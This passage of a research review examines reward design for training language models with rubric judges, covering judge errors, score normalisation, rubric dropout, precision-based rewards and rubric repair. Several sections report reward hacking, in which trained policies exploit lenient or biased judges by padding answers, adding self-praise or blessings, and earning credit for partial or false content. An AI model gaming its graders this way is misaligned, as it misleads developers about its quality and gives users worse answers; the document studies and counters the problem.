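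To train the reasoning scorer, Han and colleagues took 6,000 coding and arithmetic problems with good reasoning and had a language model insert errors, such as a missing edge case or a wrong unit. Another model scored each version on five dimensions. The scorer learned to predict these scores and to rank the good version above the flawed ones, without seeing the final answer. On arithmetic problems kept out of training, it ranked the good version higher in 99% of comparisons. However, the same procedure produced the flaws in the training and test data, so this result is little evidence of how well the scorer would detect the mistakes a planner might make on its own.

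They then trained planners from Qwen2.5-7B on programming with several rewards. The table gives the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49% |
| Tests only | 52.28% |
| Tests plus trained scorer, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Trained scorer times uplift, without tests | 52.69% |
| Tests plus prompted judge times uplift | 51.54% |
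| Tests plus trained scorer times uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89% |

Adding the trained scorer's output directly to the test result did slightly worse than using the tests alone. The same scorer helped when uplift determined whether its score counted. The prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same kind of rubric, gave no improvement even with uplift. In this experiment, the improvement needed both a good scorer and a good rule for using its score.

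One programming problem is to count the vowels in a word, with "y" counted only at the end. The planner trained on tests alone listed "y" among the vowels and then added a separate rule for a final "y", so the executor could count it twice. TraceLift's planner kept the two rules apart. It also averaged fewer tokens (136 against 166), so longer reasoning does not explain the gain.

TraceLift's lead over training on tests is 32 of 1,228 problems, and some of it could be chance. Estimating uplift from five attempts should be more accurate than from three, but it lowered the score to 53.18%, or 21 fewer problems solved. Han and colleagues suggest that extra averaging weakens the contrast between responses, but variation between runs could also explain the drop. They describe their main results as averages over three seeds, yet every programming score matches a whole number of solved problems,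 which is very unlikely for averages of three separately trained planners. TraceLift also beat training on tests or answers with two other models, and in mathematics as well as programming, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, which is stronger evidence that it helps.

A planner could raise the uplift by writing the program inside its reasoning. One dimension of the scorer's programming rubric discourages this, but the arithmetic rubric has no such dimension. Still, the arithmetic planner learned to solve problems itself. When it also had to write the answers, it scored 70.2% across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.6% after training on answers alone.

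### A judge that gives everyone full marks

The prompted judge failed for a simple reason. Of 600 responses logged during training, it gave 573 a perfect score. Han and colleagues prove that a constant score adds nothing to the ranking. If every response in a group has the score $c$, and $q$ is the executor's chance of success with a given response, the average reward is

$$0.5\,(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

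GRPO subtracts the last term because it is the same for the whole group, and divides out the factor $0.5(1+c)$ because it is a positive constant. This ranks the responses by $q$, exactly as if the reward came from the tests alone.

The result also holds for an accurate judge. If all sixteen responses deserve full marks, their scores can't distinguish them. Training depends on whether the judge can tell apart responses to the same problem, and the trained scorer had learned from comparisons between such responses. A larger prompted judge might also have been able to tell them apart, but Han and colleagues did not test one.

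By this argument, the prompted judge should have matched the tests-only reward. It solved nine fewer problems, a difference small enough to be chance.

### Dimensions with different spreads

A judge can also have the opposite problem, where scores on one dimension vary so much that they outweigh the rest. Suppose four responses have correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and clarity scores of 1, 5, 1 and 5 on a five-point scale. The sums are 2, 6, 1 and 5, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.73, +1.21, −1.21 and +0.73. Training then discourages the right answer with unclear writing and reinforces the wrong answer with clear writing. No one chose to give clarity more weight, but it accounts for most of the differences between the sums because its scores have a standard deviation of 2, four times that of correctness.

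*GDPO* (2026) responds by normalising each reward separately before adding. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, explains, this applies the GRPO formula to one reward at a time. Response $i$ then receives the sum

$$\sum_{k}\frac{R_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $R_{i,k}$ is its score on reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. GDPO normalises these sums again over the whole batch, so that extra rewards do not make the updates larger. In the example, the sums before this last step are 0, +2, −2 and 0. Clarity no longer outweighs correctness.

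Separate normalisation also preserves differences that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the responses +1 and −1 whether the other response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives them ±1 if it earns one and ±2 if it earns both, before the batch step. In tool-use training, *GDPO* reports better progress than GRPO on both the format and the correctness of the calls.

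With equal spread, the unclear right answer and the clear wrong one in the example now tie at zero, so a developer who cares more about correctness still has to give it more weight. Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. If a judge gives fifteen of sixteen responses a perfect score and the other one 0.9, GDPO turns that difference into an advantage of about −3.9. Under GRPO, with the judge's score simply added to a correctness reward that half of the group earns, it would shift the advantage by only about 0.2. A judge that nearly always gives full marks could therefore disrupt training under GDPO even though it is harmless under GRPO.

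*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines GDPO with a multiplier. It trains a small model to decide whether a user's message breaks any of a company's written rules, and to write out its reasoning only for difficult rules. It normalises the rewards for format, correctness and the decision to reason separately, so that variation in the format scores cannot overwhelm correctness. A judge also scores the quality of the reasoning, and this score multiplies the correctness reward rather than being added as a separate reward.

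When reasoning corrects a verdict that would otherwise have been wrong, the multiplier ranges from 0.5 for the worst reasoning to 1.5 for the best. For a wrong verdict, poor reasoning increases the penalty by up to half, but good reasoning never reduces it. TraceLift does the opposite, penalising harmful reasoning more when it looks good.

The multiplier is also capped at 1 when the verdict would have been right without reasoning. On an easy rule, a correct verdict with reasoning earns 0.8, while correctly skipping the reasoning earns 1. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise the 0.8 to 1.2 and teach the model to write elegant reasoning it did not need.

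To test whether reasoning is needed, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also sample a verdict without it, much as TraceLift runs its executor with and without a plan. With this comparison but no quality score, the model used reasoning for 25% of the rules, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was 78.1. Adding the quality score raised F1 to 80.0 and the share of rules with reasoning to 37%. Without the comparison, the model soon used reasoning for nearly every rule and reached an F1 score of about 80.

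## Rubric scores on medical and scientific answers

Questions such as whether allergies could explain a cough have no answer key, so the reward usually consists entirely of the judge's verdicts on a rubric. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge and with a strong one, and measured how much of the rise in reward was real improvement.

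### Two judges and a panel

The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 scientific ones, writing 16 responses to each. Language models had written a separate rubric for each prompt, averaging about 26 criteria. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on responses from the untrained policy, and with human experts' verdicts on a different set of responses. The table gives errors as shares of all criteria, and agreement with experts as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails.

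| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: wrongly accepted | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medicine: wrongly rejected | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Medicine: match with experts | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Science: wrongly accepted | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: wrongly rejected | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Science: match with experts | 74.5 | 80.1 |

The strong judge makes less than half as many errors when measured against the panel, but its lead is only 4 to 6 points when measured against experts. Against experts, it does about as well as the panel's members, who scored between 79.4 and 81.3. So the panel is not obviously right when it disagrees with the strong judge.

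### The exploitation rate

To find out what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it every 25 updates on 300 prompts from outside the training set. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

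$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits five criteria, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The whole panel rejects the criteria with weights 4 and 2, and two of its three members reject the one with weight 3. The rate is (4 + 2)/15, or 40%. The criterion with weight 3 does not count as an error because the panel was split, which makes the measure conservative.

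| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge gave about six false new credits for every ten that at least one panel member supported at the start of training, and about nineteen for every ten at the end. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false share of new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not confined to small policies. Each setting had only one training run.

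The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because genuine ones become rarer. It also counts a criterion again each time the policy loses and regains it. So a rate of 65% means that most of the latest gains are false, not that the policy is getting worse.

A separate test shows that the policy did get somewhat worse. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and none of it was in the training data. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter, but its own scores give 19%). Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and hardly fell. With the weak judge, the policy was still better than before training, so the judge's errors wasted only part of the training.

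### Three ways to accept too much

The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described why each one happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. For example, it might accept one sign of dehydration when the criterion asks for three. In 35%, the judge credited something the response never said. For the criterion "states that antibiotics do not work against viruses", it might accept "your cold is viral, so rest and drink plenty of fluids", because a reader could infer the missing statement. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related but different claim, such as "you may need boosters over time" for a criterion that requires a second vaccine dose after four weeks.

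The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general difficulties of grading with rubrics, not weaknesses of one model. Better wording might prevent some of them. For example, splitting the dehydration criterion into three, with one sign each, would give the judge less opportunity to give credit for a partial answer.

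*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, also finds that rubric judges err mostly by being too lenient. It reports that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where 50% is chance.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to say which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the response. The feature was a set of words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a fixed layout. They used the rubric score without the bonus to check whether the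 answers were still improving.

The experiments tested each bonus on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. Six of the eight policies learned to collect the bonus while their rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The final score was 44.4 with a bonus for certain words, 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The self-praise policy scored lower than the untrained model even though its reward still included the rubric score.

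Policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On HealthBench, exploitation began at about step 68 for blessings, 91 for words and 460 for self-praise. The order matches how often each feature appeared in good responses early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature among successful responses divided by its odds among the others. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings and 0.57 for self-praise, so self-praise was more common in poor responses. GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring response, so a feature that good responses rarely contain is reinforced less often, and the policy takes longer to learn that it raises the reward.

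By the same reasoning, a judge's bias toward long or thorough-looking answers should be among the first to cause problems, because good medical answers are often long and thorough too.

### Knowing when to stop

Calling three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. Their self-internalization gap uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each question, and compared how likely the policy found each response with and without the rubric in view:

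$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\bigl[\ell^{\text{without}}(o) - \ell^{\text{with}}(o)\bigr]$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $o$. The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.7 means that seeing the rubric makes a typical token about twice as likely. As the policy learns to write unprompted what it would have written with the rubric in front of it, the gap closes.

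Responses written with the rubric make a good target because even the untrained policy does well when its prompt includes the criteria. In medicine, the panel scored its responses 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Much of the shortfall without the rubric therefore came from missing information about which points would be graded, rather than an inability to make them.

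Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. But choosing a checkpoint by the gap instead of the training reward brought only a small benefit in these runs. The checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.5% to 1.8% below the best panel score, and the one chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below it. The gap also cannot be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures closeness to responses written for that same rubric.

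Wang and colleagues instead gave the training logs to an agent that compares early and late responses. The agent detected all six cases of hacking without seeing the bonus, and placed the start of each within six steps of the range they had calculated. The test included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a criterion counts towards the reward at every update, a policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy it can profit every time. In August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed leaving out a random part of each rubric at every update. The reward becomes

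$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the judge's verdict and $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays in. At least three criteria always stay. All sixteen responses to a prompt face the same selection, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different tests.

Randomly dropping half the criteria halves a response's expected lead over its group, whichever criteria the lead comes from, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one response leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3 for the first response and about 1.2 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore gives a less steady signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as the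 intuition behind the method, not as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini again as the weak judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge on questions and rubrics from other benchmarks. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
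|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, in which they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medicine with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% for training with the full rubric. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are larger than the difference between those two runs.

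Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a policy scoring 67.5%, well above the late scores with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is.

Many rubrics also contain near-copies of the same criterion. If a rubric has three such copies and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point lead came from the setting that was run twice, and it shrinks to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are averaged.

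### Correct verdicts, worse answers

Neither a better judge nor a changing selection of criteria can penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric. When the same three models compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

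| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The strong judge still helped limit the loss in quality. By one panel member's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points after training with the strong judge and by 2.26 points with the weak one. In science, the drops were 0.31 and 1.65 points.

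Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics is at fault. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one asks the judge to check, and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to things a response should contain. Most of that is for facts, lists and topics, and the rest is for disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% goes to avoiding faults, such as false statements or invented details. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated.

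The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. It met more of the criteria about content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those about faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Some rubrics even encourage padding. Yang and colleagues print one from the same medical collection, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A single age range would answer it. The rubric's criteria include a brief, direct statement, but also at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of anatomical factors.

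Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance. During training, responses satisfied more content criteria, grew longer, and received lower ratings from the panel, but something else about the training could have caused all of these changes.

The fall in factual correctness also depends partly on how the panel measured it. The panel was instructed to rate responses by their number of false claims, with 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so a response that became almost three times as long with the same proportion of errors would lose points. As the policy met more content criteria on a given prompt, it tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false showed no such trend. Longer answers with a similar error rate may explain much of the drop, though more false statements are still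 a problem for patients.

How much the panel prefers the untrained policy may also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several trained policies with the untrained one under the original instructions and an alternative set. One trained policy won 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under the alternative. They did not report results for the standard rubric reward under the alternative instructions, so it is unclear whether the 78.4% preference would hold.

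Adding up the criteria may be another cause. A response can then miss the one decision that matters and make up the points elsewhere, as in the earlier example where three lesser criteria offset an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical consultations. In one response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that related ones had to be met together, the policy recovered a third of the quality it had lost. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone can't have been the main problem there.

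A generated rubric can also reward a falsehood directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one example, a response that gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than an honest response that gave no definite figure.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding criteria about faults and by giving such criteria more weight, but neither change helped much. They used the same medical prompts and starting policy as Mahmoud and colleagues, with a different judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. In another, they raised the weights of existing criteria about faults.

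A likely reason is that the judge marks the whole response pass or fail on each general criterion. If all sixteen responses contain some padding, they all fail, so GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from on that criterion, and a policy that removes half its padding gets no extra reward.

Their own reward, called FORK, grades every sentence. The ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the desired content that the response includes. FORK adds precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. If $P$ is precision and $C$ is the rubric score, the reward is

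$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

where $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to the rubric score. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria. A response of five sentences meets three of them, and four of its sentences are necessary and correct. A response of twenty sentences meets all four criteria, but only six of its sentences qualify. The ordinary reward prefers the longer response, by 1.00 to 0.75. With $\beta = 1$, FORK gives 0.77 to the shorter response and 0.46 to the longer one.

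To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge links each criterion to the sentences that help meet it. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among its sentences. Two sentences that repeat the same advice get half a point each, while a sentence that meets two criteria by itself gets two points. The judge then sets a threshold for the response, and sentences that score below it count as unnecessary.

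The table gives results on medical test prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the reference judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the untrained one when judging without the rubric.

| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
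| Rubric with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with heavier weights on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the untrained policy | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The standard reward produced very long answers here. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then started again with a more detailed version of the same advice. It did this several times. Each new round might satisfy one more criterion, and the reward did not penalize repetition.

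FORK kept most of the gain in rubric score and removed most of the extra text. In science, its win rate on test prompts was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for the standard reward. This measure favours FORK, because the reference judge's instructions emphasise conciseness, relevance and correctness, which are close to what FORK rewards. FORK's ratings for factual correctness were much better than the standard reward's (4.81 against 3.77) but no better than the untrained policy's (4.90).

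Much of the improvement in win rate is possible without counting sentences. The win rate was 65.4% when the judge compared each response with one from the untrained policy and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. FORK's advantage over this reward is clearer in its rubric score, which is 5 points higher.

Necessity is hard to judge directly. When the judge simply said which sentences of 40 sample responses were necessary, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models. FORK therefore shares out points instead, and the judge's choice of threshold had a higher correlation with the stronger models, 0.76. Because sentences are what is counted, a policy could raise its precision by packing several claims into one long sentence, much as ScalePRM's policies merged their steps. This is riskier, though, because one false claim spoils the whole sentence.

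### Repairing the rubric before training

Another way to deal with gaps in a rubric is to find them before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model attacks a rubric and another repairs it. The attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, the repairer rewrites the rubric. The new version must give the faulty response a lower score and pass a review that checks that the other valid criteria are still there. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

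For example, suppose the only criterion in a rubric for a question about the capital of France is that the response names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a criterion for the location. Repaired rubrics don't have to be much longer. On one test set, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

On nine sets of response pairs, rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better response a higher score 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when RubricArmor's attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty response, perhaps because some of those faults were imaginary and the resulting repairs to the rubric penalized good responses.

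Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies with rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chat requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with directly written rubrics, and 33.6% with RubricArmor. The correction suggests that longer answers did not produce the gain.

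This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. None of the training used medical questions, and the researchers did not track whether the reward diverged from a reference judge's scores. A repaired rubric also covers only the faults the attacker produced. The new criterion catches an answer that places Paris in Asia, but a policy that gives the wrong population for the city would still get full marks. A check on every sentence, as in FORK, could catch both mistakes if the judge has the relevant facts.

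## Pass or fail, three grades or ten points

Repairing a rubric changes what the judge looks for. A developer can also keep the criteria and change how many grades the judge can give on each: true or false, three grades, or a rating out of ten. More grades let the judge separate more responses, which matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

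### When every response earns the same

As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, a pass-or-fail reward teaches GRPO nothing whenever all the responses in a group pass or all of them fail. If each response passes with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $G$ is the number of responses. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the policy passes half the time, and 66% when it passes 95% of the time or only 5%. A policy therefore runs out of useful prompts as it improves, and *What Broke & Why* recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step.

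The problem is much worse if a response has to meet an entire rubric to receive any reward. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about the heart, using GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether each criterion held. They then used the verdicts on 6,000 responses from training to calculate the rewards that eight formulas would have given. A formula that required every desired property and no faults would have rewarded 21 responses and given nothing to one that had 92% of the available points. A formula that rewarded the share of points would have given some reward to 62.2% of the responses.

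The responses came in 1,000 groups of six, and the pass-or-fail formula would have provided no learning signal in at least 979 of them. This is a recalculation, since Ahmadi and colleagues did not train a policy on the pass-or-fail reward, but such a policy would probably have learned little. The 62.2% is a less direct measure of what graded rewards contribute, because it counts all responses that earned something, and six responses that all earn 0.7 provide no more learning signal than six that all earn zero.

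Ahmadi and colleagues trained policies with five graded rewards. Two of their own formulas raised accuracy on heart questions from HealthBench from 36.2% to about 50%, while the weighted sum used by Gunjal and colleagues reached 39.6% and a single overall rating reached 41.2%. A third reward of their own, labelled "neural", brought no statistically significant gain. All five rewards are graded, so grading can't explain these differences. Ahmadi and colleagues partly credit a bonus in one formula that grows with the length of the rubric and is meant to strengthen learning on demanding prompts. But the bonus multiplies the rewards of all six answers to a prompt by the same number, and GRPO removes that number when it divides by the standard deviation. The other successful formula had no such bonus and did about as well. The formulas also weight criteria and penalize faults differently, which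 seems a more likely cause.

Grades can also come from a second score added to the outcome reward. *ARBOR* (2026) added rubric scores for agents that search for information. Attempts then received different rewards in 32–42% of the groups where every attempt had the same outcome, mostly groups where every attempt had failed.

### True or false against a rating out of ten

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test the scale most directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The judge scored one criterion at a time, as true or false in some runs and as a whole number from 0 to 10 in others. Everything else stayed the same, including the weighted sum that turned the verdicts into a reward. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on four sets of test questions.

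Zhang and colleagues measure the tie rate, the share of pairs of responses in a group that have equal rewards. In their example, six of a group's eight responses get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. That makes 15 of the 28 pairs ties, a tie rate of 53.6%. The group still provides a training signal, since GRPO gives the six an advantage of +0.47 each and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. But GRPO can't favor the best of the six over the worst.

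The table shows the gain or loss in points from using ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over repeated runs, first for true-or-false verdicts and then for ratings.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | Medical test set | ResearchQA | Science test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 (0.6, 0.7) | −1.1 (0.4, 1.4) | +2.9 (2.1, 7.1) | +3.1 (0.3, 1.9) |
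| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.8 (0.5, 0.8) | +0.2 (0.8, 0.4) | −0.3 (0.6, 1.3) | −1.1 (0.5, 0.2) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 (1.4, 0.3) | +0.5 (0.5, 0.6) | +1.9 (0.5, 2.8) | +1.5 (0.6, 0.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.8 (0.4, 0.3) | +0.5 (0.4, 0.5) | +3.2 (0.7, 1.4) | −0.2 (0.7, 1.1) |

Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the scale made no difference, they would win ten or more 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings won seven of eight, and they would win at least seven by chance only 3.5% of the time. That figure is a little too low, because each trained policy was tested on two sets of questions, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

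The differences are also small, with ratings gaining an average of 1.1 points with the stronger judge and less than half a point with the weaker one. Only five of the sixteen differences are larger than the two standard deviations added together, and four of those favor ratings while one favors true or false. With a 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, ratings did better in three of four comparisons, though these used the best checkpoint of each run. So there is fair evidence that ratings help a little with a capable judge, but no good evidence that they help with a weak one.

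Zhang and colleagues think ratings help because they break ties, and ratings did lower the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. But there was less to gain here than in the heart experiment, because a rubric adds up several verdicts, so the total already has many possible values even if each verdict has only two. Under true-or-false verdicts, 26–38% of pairs were tied, but all eight responses earned the same reward in only 3–8% of groups.

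Another of their experiments suggests that ties matter even less. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts on medical answers without explaining them, 69% of pairs from the Qwen3-1.7B policy were tied, and 39% of groups had no differences and so gave the policy no signal. With explanations, the figures were 35% and 6%. The two trained policies nevertheless scored almost the same, 26.2% and 26.1% on HealthBench and 32.3% and 32.1% on the other medical test. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so the gap between them may have narrowed later.

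Ratings weren't consistently more accurate either, judged against three stronger models. They raised the weaker judge's accuracy in three of four settings and lowered the stronger judge's in all four, although the stronger judge was the one whose ratings trained better policies. But accuracy is calculated differently for verdicts and ratings. A true-or-false verdict is right or wrong against a majority vote, while a rating's accuracy drops by 0.1 for each point between it and the average of the three models' ratings. A judge that gives 8 where the average is 8.7 scores 0.93, and even a badly wrong rating can earn partial credit.

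The same goes for stability. The judges agreed with themselves more often when rating than when answering true or false in seven of eight settings. But a change from 6 to 7 counts as a tenth of a disagreement, while a change from false to true counts as a whole one.

Breaking a tie helps only if the better response gets the higher rating, because GRPO acts on chance differences between ratings as strongly as on real ones. This could explain why the weaker judge's ratings helped so little, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. A judge that gives nearly every response full marks, like the prompted judge in Han and colleagues' experiments, leaves most of a ten-point scale unused.

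### Breaking ties without asking for more grades

A judge's uncertainty can also provide finer scores. A language model that writes "4" on a five-point scale might have given 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, for an expected rating of 4.4. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) combined such ratings from two judges, giving the more certain one more weight. The policy trained on these ratings scored 33.0% on HealthBench, below the 33.9% reached with the best single judge and whole-number ratings. The score rose to 36.4% only when training also ignored responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. Across the five single judges, policy scores ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, so the choice of judge mattered more in these runs than the switch to a continuous score.

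Another option is to keep true-or-false verdicts but get more information from them, since adding them up can give equal rewards to responses that met different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a method from educational testing in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. A small network estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. Difficulty estimates alone separated 83% of the tied pairs in medicine and 39% in one science collection.

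Averaged over four datasets, policies trained with this reward met 1.7 points more of the criteria than those trained on the sum. Each condition had a single training run. The method assumes that a better response is more likely to meet each criterion. A rubric that asks for both completeness and brevity might break that assumption.

### Four values against eleven

Finer grading scales don't always train better models. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to check code. It read a programming question with two solutions, usually one right and one wrong, and rated both. Its reward depended on whether it rated the right one higher, and by how much. The policy gave the grades itself, and its reward came from known labels rather than a judge.

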